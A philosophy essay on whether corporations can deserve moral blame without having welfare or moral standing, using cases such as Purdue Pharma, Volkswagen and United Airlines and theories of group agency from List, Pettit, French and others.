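# Blame without welfare: corporations as the test case for answerability in things that cannot be harmed

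## What is owed to a thing and what can be demanded of it

Philosophers who study corporate moral responsibility ask whether a company can itself deserve blame, in addition to the people who own it or work for it. People condemn companies in the same terms they use for one another, yet few believe that a company feels anything, or that things can go badly for it as they can for a person or a dog. If this condemnation is sometimes justified, then moral demands can apply to something that has no welfare of its own.

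Purdue Pharma, the American maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, is a recent example. On 28 April 2026 a federal judge in Newark, New Jersey, sentenced the company for crimes it had admitted. Purdue had falsely told the US Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep its pills off the black market, and it had paid doctors through a speakers' programme to prescribe them. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, reported that the judge listened to about five hours of statements from people who had lost relatives to opioids or had struggled with addiction themselves, and described a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, the acting attorney general said the company had "willfully rejected the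 law". Prosecutors had charged no employee or owner. The chairman, who had taken the post to steer Purdue through bankruptcy, apologised on the company's behalf "for everything they did".

Under the settlement that followed, Purdue was to cease to exist and a new company was to take its place. For a human being, that would be a death sentence. Many speakers asked the judge to reject the deal, and one said it was not justice. In Mulvihill's account, nobody felt sorry for Purdue.

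The way people treated Purdue suggests that we owe it little or nothing for its own sake, but that we may demand a good deal of it and blame it when it fails to do what we demand.

### Patients, agents and subjects

A *moral patient* is something to which we owe moral consideration for its own sake. Philosophers also say it has moral standing, or moral status. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A *moral agent* is something that can act for moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for what it does.

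In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins uses agency to cover the capacities to act, to reason about morality, to take on duties and to deserve praise or blame. Patiency covers the capacities to benefit, to hold rights and to merit respect. Collins warns that something might have some of the capacities under one term without having the others. For instance, it might have duties and still be the wrong sort of thing to blame, and blame is what people argue about in the case of corporations.

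A thing is *blameworthy* when blame would be fitting, whether or not anyone blames it. De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, explains fittingness through the standards internal to an attitude or a speech act. Fear, for example, is fitting only towards what is dangerous, however useful or harmful the fear may be. A hostage can fittingly demand her release even if the demand will only bring her more abuse. Blame works the same way, so whether companies are blameworthy doesn't depend on whether blaming them improves their behaviour or whether they take any notice.

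Three further terms describe what companies seem to lack. A *welfare subject* is a being whose life can go better or worse for it. *Sentience* is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. *Phenomenal consciousness* is felt experience of any kind.

Philosophers use the word "subject" for both moral patients and moral agents. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, held that being a "subject-of-a-life", with a memory, a sense of the future and interests in one's own welfare, is enough for moral status, as Kurki (2023) recounts in *Legal Personhood*. Regan's subject is a subject of experience, but a subject can also be someone who is subject to something, as citizens are to the law. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, use "moral subjects" for things that have obligations or bear responsibility, and "moral objects" for things to which we can owe something, although earlier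 in the same introduction they write of owing things to particular moral subjects. From here on, *subjecthood* means being something we can make moral demands of and blame for not meeting them. It is close to moral agency and implies nothing about an inner life.

### The four combinations

Crossing the two questions gives a grid with four cells.

| | We owe it consideration for its own sake | We owe it nothing for its own sake |
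|---|---|---|
| **We can make moral demands of it** | an adult human being | a corporation (disputed) |
| **We cannot** | an infant | a stone |

Most adults are both agents, who can be held answerable for what they do, and patients, to whom things are owed. An infant is only a patient. We owe it a great deal, but it would be unreasonable to resent it for crying. A stone is neither. Philosophers disagree about whether something can be an agent without being a patient.

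Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, thinks that there probably cannot be moral agents that are not also moral patients, unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Jang (2023), in *Can AI Systems Be Moral Agents Without Being Moral Patients?*, describes the same assumption as standard but open to challenge. On this assumption, agency requires more than patiency, so anything that qualifies as an agent already qualifies as a patient. By contrast, Collins reports that most writers on *group agents*, which are organised groups that form and act on judgements and aims not reducible to those of their members, accept that groups can be blameworthy but have no moral rights of their own. Silver (2018), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, found the same view even among the strongest advocates of corporate responsibility, and set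 out to refute it.

Some philosophers take for granted that a thing can be a moral agent without being a moral patient, which others regard as barely possible. The idea that agency is a higher bar than patiency fits humans and other animals well, since every creature we know that can reason about right and wrong can also feel, but it was generalised from cases that don't include companies. Kantians have a better reason for linking agency and patiency. They hold that persons are the only moral agents and the only things we owe anything for their own sakes, and that a person's capacity for autonomy gives rise to moral rights. An autonomous corporation would then be owed respect as well as being subject to moral demands. Collins observes that philosophers have tended to treat this result as a mark against Kantianism rather than a reason to respect corporations. *Zombies Incorporated* instead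 defends the argument that, because standard agents are due a certain kind of moral concern, it counts against a theory of corporate agency if the theory makes corporations moral patients.

### Duties to a thing and duties about it

Owing something *to* a thing is different from having a duty that concerns it. Lovett and Riedener point out that you can have obligations concerning your hat, even though your hat has no moral status. If you borrowed the hat, you owe it to the owner to return it in good condition. A duty owed to someone is a *directed* duty. In de Kenessey's example, someone who stamps on your sandcastle out of destructive glee not only acts wrongly but also wrongs you.

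Whom a duty is owed to matters most after someone has broken it. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* holds that this person is the one who should receive the apology and redress, and who has the power to forgive. De Kenessey argues that "owing" covers two relations. One is the constraint that a promise or property right places on other people, which the promisee or right-holder can usually waive. The other is accountability, in which the wronged person can fittingly demand that the duty be met, resent its breach and decide whether to forgive.

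Someone who owes amends for breaking an obligation usually deserves blame as well, but not always. Suppose a colleague has promised you comments on a draft by Friday but has to take a sick child to hospital that day. The colleague ought to break the promise. You are still owed an explanation and some attempt to make up for it, but resentment would be out of place, because resentment fits only when someone has failed to do what they ought to have done, all things considered. The same should hold for companies. A firm can owe compensation for a justified breach without deserving blame, so a claim about corporate blame has to include the words "without excuse".

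In Purdue's case, it is easy to see to whom most duties are owed. Purdue owed honesty to the patients who took its pills, and they can resent the company; a stranger who reads about the case can feel indignation on their behalf. The settlement also calls for the release of millions of Purdue's internal documents. That duty concerns Purdue, but if anyone can complain of its breach, it is the public. To be a moral patient, a corporation would have to be owed a duty itself.

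Some everyday cases suggest that we can owe something to an organisation. Lovett and Riedener imagine someone who signs a contract with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then does nothing. The university seems to have a complaint, even after a complete change of staff. An orphan raised well by a children's home seems to owe the home gratitude, even if everyone who worked there has since left. Yet Goldman Sachs has no claim to a vote. Lovett and Riedener trace the apparent claims to the members, who have an interest in taking part in group action that succeeds. On their view, the organisation itself can have no claims on us.

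### No experience, no welfare, no standing

Someone who says there is nothing to pity in Purdue may mean that it has no experiences, no welfare, or no moral standing. These are separate claims, and inferring one from another requires a theory.

Inferring that a thing has no welfare because it has no experience assumes that only what a thing feels can be good or bad for it. Some environmental philosophers deny this. Paul Taylor, whose view Silver discusses, held that anything with a good of its own deserves some respect, including plants and micro-organisms. Silver extends this idea to companies, on the grounds that it is good for a company to earn more than it spends and bad for it to lose market share. A doubter will reply that oil is good for an engine in much the same sense, yet nobody's life goes better when the engine runs. Facts about companies can't settle this disagreement because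 it is about what welfare is.

The inference from having no welfare to having no moral standing also needs support. Utilitarians supply it, since they hold that to count morally is to have one's welfare-related interests counted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers allow reasons to act for a thing's sake that are based on something other than its welfare, such as its autonomy. Silver considers five proposed grounds of moral status: having ends, having intellectual abilities, being able to care, sentience, and phenomenal experience. Only the last two are plainly about feeling. People also argue over the moral status of species, ecosystems and mountains without supposing that a mountain feels anything. Those who grant such things moral status may be wrong, but they are not contradicting themselves.

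Even a phenomenally conscious creature could lack sentience in the sense used here. One can imagine it seeing colours and hearing sounds without ever finding any of it pleasant or unpleasant.

Writers on group agency have often crossed all these gaps at once. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) is a leading defence of the idea that groups can be agents, take as a working assumption that groups lack whatever makes individual human beings distinctively valuable, "such as sentience of the right kind". Silver fairly objects that they give no argument about which characteristic matters or why corporations lack it. Kendy Hess, another defender of corporate agency, goes further, arguing that rights protect people from those who would exploit their vulnerability, and that without the possibility of "hunger, humiliation, and hatred" (quoted by Collins), it would hardly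 matter whether anyone respected those rights. That is a reason for tying rights to experience, though a Kantian would not accept it.

### Legal persons and moral persons

Purdue could plead guilty because it was a legal person. Legal persons are usually understood as beings that hold legal rights or duties, or at least can hold rights. Kurki divides them into natural persons, who are human beings, and artificial persons, such as companies and states. Natural persons can be active or passive. Adults of sound mind are active: they run their own affairs and answer for what they do. Infants are passive, since others must administer their rights and the law does not hold infants responsible. The active and passive groups closely match the two left-hand cells of the grid.

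But legal systems confer legal personhood, and Kurki reports that many legal writers think they can confer it on virtually anything. The law has also withheld it from people who plainly had moral standing. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War could not make legally enforceable contracts, but it doesn't follow that they were owed nothing. Purdue's sentence therefore does not settle either moral question.

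The word "person" has caused as much trouble in moral philosophy as "subject". The modern debate about corporate agency goes back to Peter French, who argued in 1979 that corporations could be full moral persons, equal to human beings in the moral community and with whatever privileges, rights and duties moral persons ordinarily have. His argument tied what can be demanded of a corporation to what is owed to it. On French's terms, anyone who seriously wanted to blame an oil company had to accept it as an equal member of the moral community. Lovett and Riedener show how strange this can get by imagining a lawyer who opposes the break-up of Standard Oil on the ground that the firm has a right to life.

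The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson separated the two questions in 1982 by treating corporations as moral agents but not as moral persons. Manning (1984) made the same distinction in *Corporate responsibility and corporate personhood*. Manning argued that there is a case for calling corporations moral agents, but that they are not moral persons, so we can hold them responsible without the scruples we would have about a person. (As Silver notes, "moral person" here means roughly what most writers now call a moral patient.) If Manning is right, a judge can dissolve Purdue without giving its end the weight she would give a prisoner's death.

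### The argument from corporations

With the two questions apart, the case for blame without welfare is short.

1. Blame is fitting when an entity with certain capacities for judgement and control does wrong without excuse.
2. Some corporations have those capacities.
3. Corporations have no welfare.

So blame can be fitting for something that has no welfare.

The capacities in premise 1 usually come from List and Pettit. In the version that Collins quotes, an agent is fit for blame if it faces a choice between doing something good or bad, right or wrong, has the understanding and evidence needed to judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. A company deciding what to tell a drug regulator seems to meet all three conditions. The whole argument depends on the fact that feeling is not one of them.

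The conclusion concerns only welfare. Placing corporations in the disputed cell of the grid requires a further premise, that nothing without welfare has moral standing. A Kantian could reject that premise while accepting the other three.

Critics can reject any of the premises. Against premise 2, Velasquez, in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, objects that blaming the corporation itself lets possibly innocent members be punished for what another entity did, and he regards the idea of a responsible corporation as a "dangerous organicism". Others disagree with French and his successors that a corporation's decision procedures give it judgement of its own, because they hold that it is only an association of individuals or a set of contracts between them. The judge in Newark remarked that the people who started the epidemic would serve no sentence, and these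 critics will say that only those people were ever to blame. If they are right, a corporation is no more an agent than the stone is, though something else might still be an agent without welfare.

One objection to Premise 1 is that judgement and control are not enough for blameworthiness. Collins points out that complex machines can meet List and Pettit's conditions as well as groups can, yet we do not think machines blameworthy. Collins explains this by saying that machines are not sentient, and that one function of blame is to make its target feel remorse. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that moral agency in general does not require phenomenal consciousness. But blameworthiness is only one item in the agency bundle, and it might require feeling even if the others do not. If only a being that can feel the pain of remorse is a fit target for blame, then everything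 blameworthy can suffer, and the disputed cell is empty whatever companies are like.

That leaves premise 3, which Silver denies, holding that corporations have a good of their own and are moral patients. Collins also challenges it, arguing that groups acquire something akin to sentience from their members, which allows them to be blameworthy and also gives them a few moral rights. Someone who rejects premise 3 can still blame Purdue, but has to put it in the same cell as the adult human being.

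## Group agency, or how a company can hold a judgement of its own

Blame fits a company only if the company can make judgements and control what it does. Producing decisions is not enough to show this, because a coin toss can also settle a question. A defender of corporate blame has to show that the decisions are the company's own, so that "Purdue decided" means more than "certain people at Purdue decided".

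In 1979 Peter French applied a test of agency from the philosopher Donald Davidson to companies. By this test, a person is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under some true description. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar outside without meaning to, and they are the agent of both. French argued that a company's *internal decision structure* makes it possible to describe the company as acting intentionally. The structure consists of an organisational chart, which sets out posts and levels of authority, and rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising which decisions count as the company's. French imagined three executives who read reports from their staff and then vote for Gulf Oil to join a uranium cartel. This can be described as three people casting votes, each perhaps for private reasons. It can also be described as Gulf Oil joining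 a cartel, and the company did so for reasons of its own if the decision followed its procedures and carried out its established policy.

*Zombies Incorporated* connects this account to the Humean theory of motivation, on which an action is an event that a belief and a desire together cause and make sense of. Gulf Oil, for example, joins the cartel because it wants profit and believes that the cartel will bring it. French later gave up the original version of the view and accepted that moral agency can be separated from moral personhood.

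A sceptic can accept the redescription and still doubt that the company decided anything itself. The executives also decided to join the cartel, so "Gulf Oil decided" may just be another way of describing what they did. French's case would be stronger if a decision structure could produce a judgement that none of the executives held.

### The discursive dilemma

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes how that can happen. The workers in an employee-owned company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them vote as follows.

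| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee A** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Employee B** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Employee C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A doubts that the measure would work, B thinks the danger is slight, and C finds the loss too great, so all three reasonably reject the sacrifice. Yet two of the three accept each premise. A direct vote on the sacrifice would be unanimously against it, but if they vote on each premise and the company adopts the conclusion that follows, it makes a sacrifice that all three oppose.

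The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found a milder form of the problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if his negligence caused an injury and he had a duty of care to the victim. One judge accepts only causation, another accepts only the duty, and a third accepts both. Each element has a majority, but only one of the three judges would find the defendant liable. The conflict arises whenever each premise has a majority but no majority accepts them all. With two premises, at least one person must accept both, because two majorities of the same group always overlap. With three premises, the majorities may have no member in common, so the employees can arrive at a conclusion that nobody believes.

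List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it has to accept any consistent set of individual opinions, give each member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A group could require unanimity, but then it would be unable to reach a view on many pressing matters. Pettit calls the resulting choice the *discursive dilemma*. A group can base each judgement on its members' views on that question, or it can ensure that its judgements are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

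### Why earlier judgements bind a group

A committee that meets once could pick whichever result it preferred, but Pettit's argument is about groups that pursue a purpose over time and so build up a record. Suppose a political party announces in March, after a majority vote, that it will not raise taxes. In June a majority votes to spend more on defence. In September the party has to decide whether to increase other spending. Two members would keep taxes down, one by spending more on defence and cutting elsewhere, the other by cutting defence and spending more elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on everything. All three have coherent plans, but a majority vote in September would commit the party to spending more on everything with no new taxes to pay for it.

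Pettit thinks such a party would be a laughing stock. Actions based on incompatible judgements can't all serve the same purpose, and a group that tolerates them will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. The party could sometimes stay consistent by going back on its tax pledge or its defence policy, but if it dropped its commitments whenever they became awkward, nobody could take them seriously. So most of the time it has to decide the new question according to its earlier judgements, whatever its members now think. This holds even if the members never agreed on their reasons for voting as they did in March and June, because the party is bound by the judgements it has on record.

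Companies accumulate such records in contracts, budgets, safety policies and statements to regulators. The argument shows only that a company under this pressure may end up with a view that no member holds. Pettit allows that groups sometimes live with contradictions, openly or covertly. For simplicity, he also describes groups whose members all have an equal vote, and few large companies work like that. If the chief executive decides everything, the firm's judgement today may simply be the chief executive's. But even a powerful chief executive inherits promises and policies from predecessors, and the firm will be held to them.

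### From consistent judgements to agency

The employees' vote is a problem for the view, held by the philosopher Anthony Quinton, that a group's attitudes are just its members' attitudes added up. Quinton wrote that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. On this view, the employees' company cannot favour the pay sacrifice, because none of the employees does. Yet the company will spend the money, and anyone trying to predict what it will do next should treat it as believing that the danger is serious and the measure effective.

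Pettit argues that an agent is anything that behaves, within reason, as beliefs and aims require. It drops beliefs when the evidence counts against them, accepts what its other beliefs imply, and acts on its aims in light of what it believes. A group that reasons from its own earlier judgements does all this within the range of its purpose, so Pettit concludes that it is an agent in its own right, though an odd one. It perceives and remembers only through its members, cannot exist without them, and makes all-or-nothing judgements, without the degrees of confidence that animals have. In *The normative standing of group agents*, Briggs (2012) describes List and Pettit's mature position as holding that groups literally have attitudes that we cannot analyse in terms of their members' attitudes, but that good explanations of what groups do should not appeal to any force above what individuals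 think and do.

Some groups act together without being agents in this sense. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child share a goal and a plan, but once the child is safe they have no procedure for deciding what to do next. De Haan (2023), in *Group Agents, Moral Competence, and Duty-bearers*, holds that only organised groups can bear duties. On this view, a bearer of duties must be able to revise its own aims, and no other agent may have the power to interfere arbitrarily when it does so. De Haan argues that groups with a common purpose but no organisation always fail the second condition. If De Haan is right, some companies may fail it too, such as a subsidiary that looks like an instrument of its parent company because the parent can rewrite its aims at will.

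### Three conditions for responsibility

A cat has aims and pursues them sensibly, but nobody thinks it is a moral agent. List and Pettit therefore also require that a moral agent face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have control over which one it takes. Purdue clearly faced such a choice.

Purdue's capacity for moral judgement is more open to dispute, because a company has no conscience. List and Pettit answer that its members make moral judgements in their private lives, and nothing in principle stops them from proposing such judgements to the group. The group can then endorse a proposal by its usual means, such as a vote or an official's decision. De Haan (2023), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, adds that evidence must also be able to reach the people who can act on it. A senior manager will not notice every fault on a production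 line, so the company can take account of a fault only if the workers who see it can report it to someone with the authority to act. On this account, a drug company whose staff can see what is happening to its pills, and can raise the matter with those in charge, is capable of moral judgement even if nobody ever raises it.

List and Pettit argue that a company can meet the condition of control even though an individual employee always carries out the act. They note that a person's neurons do all the work when she raises her arm, and we do not conclude that she lacks control of it. They distinguish the cause that carries out an action from the cause that ensures something will carry it out. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. A company's decision to send a misleading report can work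 the same way, because if one employee refuses to write it, another will get the job. The comparison with neurons is imperfect, since an employee can refuse on moral grounds and a neuron cannot. But this difference shows that the employee also has control, which List and Pettit do not deny. Pettit argues from this that the company and its members can deserve blame together.

Pettit's later work gives more weight to speech. A *conversable* agent is one that others can reason with, because it can state its views and respond to challenges. According to Pettit's lecture *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, when I hold you responsible I assume that you can make value judgements of a kind we share, so that you will understand my criticism as charging you with a failure, and that you could have acted as those judgements required. If you go along with these assumptions and make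 no excuse, you take on responsibility for what you did. Companies talk to us constantly through executives, lawyers and press officers, and in Pettit's view the other members treat what these spokespeople say as commitments that they themselves must live up to. A firm that makes promises to its customers and complains when its suppliers break theirs would find it hard to claim that it doesn't understand what a broken promise is.

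Speech is good evidence of the capacity for moral judgement, but it does not create that capacity. A company could send apologies from a template without anyone having considered whether it did wrong. The argument from conversation therefore adds to the three conditions without replacing them.

### Which group did it?

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Alan Strudler (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that groups can be agents, but denies that a large corporation is one. His test case is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Under management's direction, engineers developed "defeat devices" that recognised when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and made its exhaust look cleaner than it was. Most of Volkswagen's employees installed windscreens, cleaned floors or served lunch, and knew nothing about the devices.

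Strudler compares Volkswagen's ordinary workers to the crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree to head south, and one of them turns the wheel while the captive crew scrub the deck. Perhaps the pirates form a group agent, but it would be absurd to say that the crew, or the prisoners in the brig, also turned the ship. Strudler thinks the same is true of Volkswagen. If the guilty agent is the management, then blaming "Volkswagen" after blaming the management adds nothing. If the agent includes the whole workforce, some principle must connect the canteen staff to the fraud. Pettit's principle is that members commit themselves to the authority of those who speak for the company. But an electrician at Volkswagen accepts only orders about electrical work. She could reasonably object to an order to serve lunch, and she has not agreed to take part in fraud.

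The pirate comparison leaves out the workers' contribution to the plan. Strudler stipulates that the crew did nothing, even unwittingly, to turn the ship, but Volkswagen's assembly workers built the cars that carried the devices. They deserve no blame, but the plan could not have worked without them. De Haan's account of group abilities also includes them, because what a company can notice and do depends on people at every level, including those with no say in its decisions. Being part of an agent in this sense does not require taking part in each of its choices, and it implies no guilt.

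Strudler's charge of redundancy also assumes that nobody is left to blame once we have blamed the management. That is true if "the management" is itself the group agent. But then a group is still to blame, and Strudler has conceded that a group agent's views can differ from those of its members. A board of directors has no more welfare of its own than Volkswagen as a whole. So even if Strudler is right that the guilty group is smaller than the firm, there can be blame without welfare, and only the habit of charging the entire firm would need to change.

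### Members, fictions and zombies

More radical critics, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* calls methodological individualists, doubt that groups can have moral agency apart from their members. The entry also describes normative individualists, who object that collective responsibility is unfair to individuals.

Velasquez makes the individualist case in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*. He argues that responsibility for a deliberate act belongs to whoever formed the intention and brought the act about by moving their own body, which they control directly. A company has no body of its own and acts only when human beings move theirs, so on this view moral responsibility can belong only to human beings.

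The requirement of bodily movement may simply describe human beings, rather than agents in general. According to the University of Vienna's summary of the work, De Haan complains that both sides in the debate tend to treat the individual case as primary, as though groups had to meet exactly the same conditions as individuals. Velasquez could answer that individuals are the only undisputed moral agents, but the requirement still needs an argument. My control over my hand seems to matter because my judgement governs what the hand does, and a company's judgement can govern what its employees do.

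Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, adds that a core argument for a separate corporate agent makes an elementary mistake related to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of each of its parts. A choir can be loud although none of its singers is, and nobody infers that something else on the stage is making the noise. Perhaps the employees' vote shows only that three people together did something that none of them did alone. On this view, a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, as a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer.

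Pettit can agree that a company consists only of its members, as a choir consists only of its singers. But a company's judgement that a danger is serious constrains what it can consistently decide from then on, while a choir's loudness tonight doesn't constrain how it sings next week. The judgement looks like a belief because it has this continuing role in the company's decisions.

Whether a company's attitudes are only a useful fiction depends partly on how we find out what it believes. Some philosophers treat group agents as black boxes and credit them with whatever attitudes make the best sense of their outward behaviour. A sceptic may suspect that such attitudes exist only in the interpreter's story. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that interpreters must look inside the group, and that their main evidence should be the attitudes of the members who take part in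 its internal processes. Claims about Volkswagen's intentions can then be wrong, because they have to fit what the engineers and managers involved thought and planned. This makes corporate attitudes less like a fiction but also ties them more closely to the attitudes of individuals, which Velasquez would welcome.

*Zombies Incorporated* focuses on experience. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but feels nothing. The paper calls companies "zombie agents" because they mimic agency without having it. It uses *standard agent* to mean one with the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being, and argues that companies have no mental states because they have no felt experience.

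Defenders of corporate blame can admit that companies are not standard agents, because their case requires only that companies have judgement and control. But the difference is a serious problem if only conscious beings can hold judgements. Pettit points out that the brain's biological material is not inherently mental either, so being made of people and procedures should not disqualify a group. This doesn't address whether a group feels anything, and someone who believes that thought depends on consciousness will say that brains produce experience and companies don't. The dispute is then about the nature of belief in general, and Strudler may be right that philosophers of mind will take a long time to settle it.

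*Zombies Incorporated* allows us to go on treating companies as responsible, partly as a kind of bluff, because doing so may improve their behaviour. This would make blame useful without making it fitting, and the case for blame without welfare needs it to be fitting.

### Could a company make itself unfit for blame?

If companies have moral capacities, they have them because of how they are organised, which they can change. De Haan asks what follows if a company reorganises so that it is no longer a moral agent. List and Pettit considered groups that keep moral questions off their agenda, but thought that few would do so and that the law should forbid it. De Haan replies that the loophole exists even if few groups use it, and that some societies will have no such law.

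A company could lose its moral competence in several ways. It could ban moral considerations from its meetings, or limit each committee to topics that leave no room for them. It could separate the people who see what is going wrong from those who make decisions, perhaps unintentionally, through a careless restructuring. Or it could send every moral question to a department that has no power. De Haan imagines an intelligence agency that wants to collect as much information as possible about everyone in the country. It sets up a unit to consider the ethics of this, but ensures that the unit's conclusions cannot affect what the agency does.

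On de Haan's view, a ruthless culture does not stop a company from being a moral agent. Imagine an investment firm full of greedy people, where anyone who raises a moral objection is demoted or fired. The others could listen to the objection and not punish the person who made it, so the firm is able to respond to moral reasons even though it doesn't. In the same way, a law firm that never settles a case is still able to settle. Frank Hindriks, another philosopher of group agency, holds the stricter view that a company is a moral agent only if it has moral policies that its members actually apply. De Haan objects that this confuses a capacity with its successful use. It would also exempt some of the firms that most deserve blame, since a company that ignored its own ethics code thoroughly enough would no longer count as a moral agent.

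De Haan's distinction between culture and structure is weaker than it looks. The members of the greedy firm could behave differently, but the members of a company that bans moral discussion could usually repeal the ban, and de Haan later relies on this. If a firm stays competent because its members can change their behaviour, it is hard to see why it would not also stay competent when they can change its rules. A formal ban may make moral argument harder to start, but that is a difference of degree.

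Even a company that has lost its competence may not escape blame for long. De Haan compares it to a man who hypnotises himself to rob a bank and shoots a teller during the robbery. While he is hypnotised, there is no point in reasoning with him. Once he recovers, we can blame him for the robbery and also for the killing, which he never planned, because he brought his condition on himself. Companies likewise have a duty to keep their moral faculties working. A company that deliberately disables itself breaks this duty, while one that does so by accident may be negligent and less to blame. Either way, once it has recovered, it can answer for what it did in the meantime. A human being might damage himself permanently, but a company's members or an outside authority can always rewrite its rules, so De Haan concludes that no company can put itself permanently beyond blame.

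Lambrecht, in *Self-induced Moral Incapacity, Collective Responsibility, and Attributability*, finds a gap in this reasoning. The robber who wakes up is the same man who planned the robbery, but a company may have to change so much in losing and regaining its competence that the earlier acts no longer belong to it. It might replace its members, aims and way of making decisions, and then say truthfully that a different company, which no longer exists, did the harm. Lambrecht therefore adds a condition that the recovered company must still stand in the right relation to the one that disabled itself. For human beings, some philosophers take this relation to be identity over time, and others continuity of psychological features. Lambrecht notes that nobody has yet developed a full account of what makes a group the same group over time. The problem also arises for companies that never disabled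 themselves. The company that takes Purdue's place can deserve blame for Purdue's lies only if it is closely enough connected to Purdue, however good its own procedures are.

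## Kinds of blame and what each requires of its target

In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured while being forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him. The next day Twitter users mentioned its account 1.2 million times, and many people threatened a boycott. A year later one of them wrote that they had paid extra several times to avoid flying United. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, find the outrage at United's denial more striking than the wrong itself, because the outrage makes sense only if United is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

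These people all blamed United, but in different ways. You can judge a company callous, demand its reasons, protest against it, stop dealing with it or be furious with it. Philosophers have proposed each of these as what blame is. Every kind requires the target to have some form of agency. Some kinds also require *uptake*, meaning that the target can understand the blame and respond to it as blame. Others may require the target to feel something. So a company could be a fitting target for some kinds of blame but not others.

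Saying that a hurricane is "to blame" for wrecking a harbour means only that it caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) separates this causal sense from the blame we give up when we forgive someone, and only the second kind matters here. No definition of this second kind has won general agreement. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that we can judge people blameworthy without blaming them, and can blame them without feeling emotion. But an account that fails as a definition of all blame may still describe something people do to companies.

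### Judgements of fault

J. J. C. Smart compared praise and dispraise to grading apples, and thought blame was a bad grade that also implies responsibility. Gary Watson described a form of blame in which we judge that someone has fallen short of a standard of excellence, and that the act is *attributable* to them because it shows what they stand for. He called attributability one of two "faces" of responsibility. The other is accountability, which concerns what we may demand of people and how we may treat them if they fail.

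The usual objection is that judging someone at fault is not enough for blame. A criminal may recognise that his partner's crime was wrong but feel only admiration for how well he carried it out. Watson himself warned that if blame were only judgement, we would be like "moral clerks" keeping a record of faults. This suggests that blame often involves more than judgement, but not that companies cannot be judged at fault. That judgement requires only that the target have attitudes of its own that show in what it does. If Pettit is right that groups have such attitudes, a company can be at fault whether or not it learns of the judgement.

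*Attributionists* think this kind of connection between agent and act is enough to make the agent blameworthy. On their view, people deserve blame for acts that express an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason, even if they could not avoid doing wrong. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, applies the theory to two imaginary companies, ACME and Wonka. ACME's decision-making rules forbid it to consider environmental reasons or to give up profit for the environment's sake. It fells the forest around an Amazon village, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. Wonka poisons a river, but it doesn't know what its waste does and has no reason to check.

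List and Pettit's conditions seem to excuse ACME, since it cannot choose the harmless option. But Piovarchy thinks the villagers can rightly go on blaming it even after they learn about its rules. ACME knows that the poison will hurt them and dumps it anyway, so it evidently does not count their injury as a reason to stop. Piovarchy compares ACME to a psychopath who cannot understand that other people matter morally, but knows that stabbing hurts and can judge that the pain is no reason to refrain. Wonka's conduct, by contrast, expresses no view of the villagers.

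De Haan's answer, that a company can be blamed for disabling itself, does not apply if ACME's founders designed the company this way from the start. Piovarchy adds that the villagers are angry about the forest, not about an earlier failure of maintenance. Tracing blame back in this way also seems to imply that someone who tries heroin once, knowing the risk, is fully to blame for every wrong their addiction later leads to.

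Judging that an injury is no reason to stop differs from being unable to consider the injury. A pocket calculator, for example, cannot consider the villagers, so it makes no judgment about their injuries. Piovarchy can reply that ACME does weigh other reasons, and that its rule against considering the environment makes clear what it counts as a reason. This reply works less well for a firm whose reporting forms happen to have no space for environmental damage. Like ACME, that firm fails to consider the damage, but it may never have decided whether the damage matters.

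Many philosophers insist that blame requires control because being blamed is unpleasant, and it seems unfair to impose that on those who could not avoid it. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, traces the deepest disagreement in the field to the role of deserved harm. Piovarchy points out that the worry about unfairness has much less force for companies, which feel no pain and whose interests count for less. If so, a company's lack of welfare makes it easier to blame. This only removes an objection, though, and the positive case for blaming ACME still depends on the judgement expressed in its conduct.

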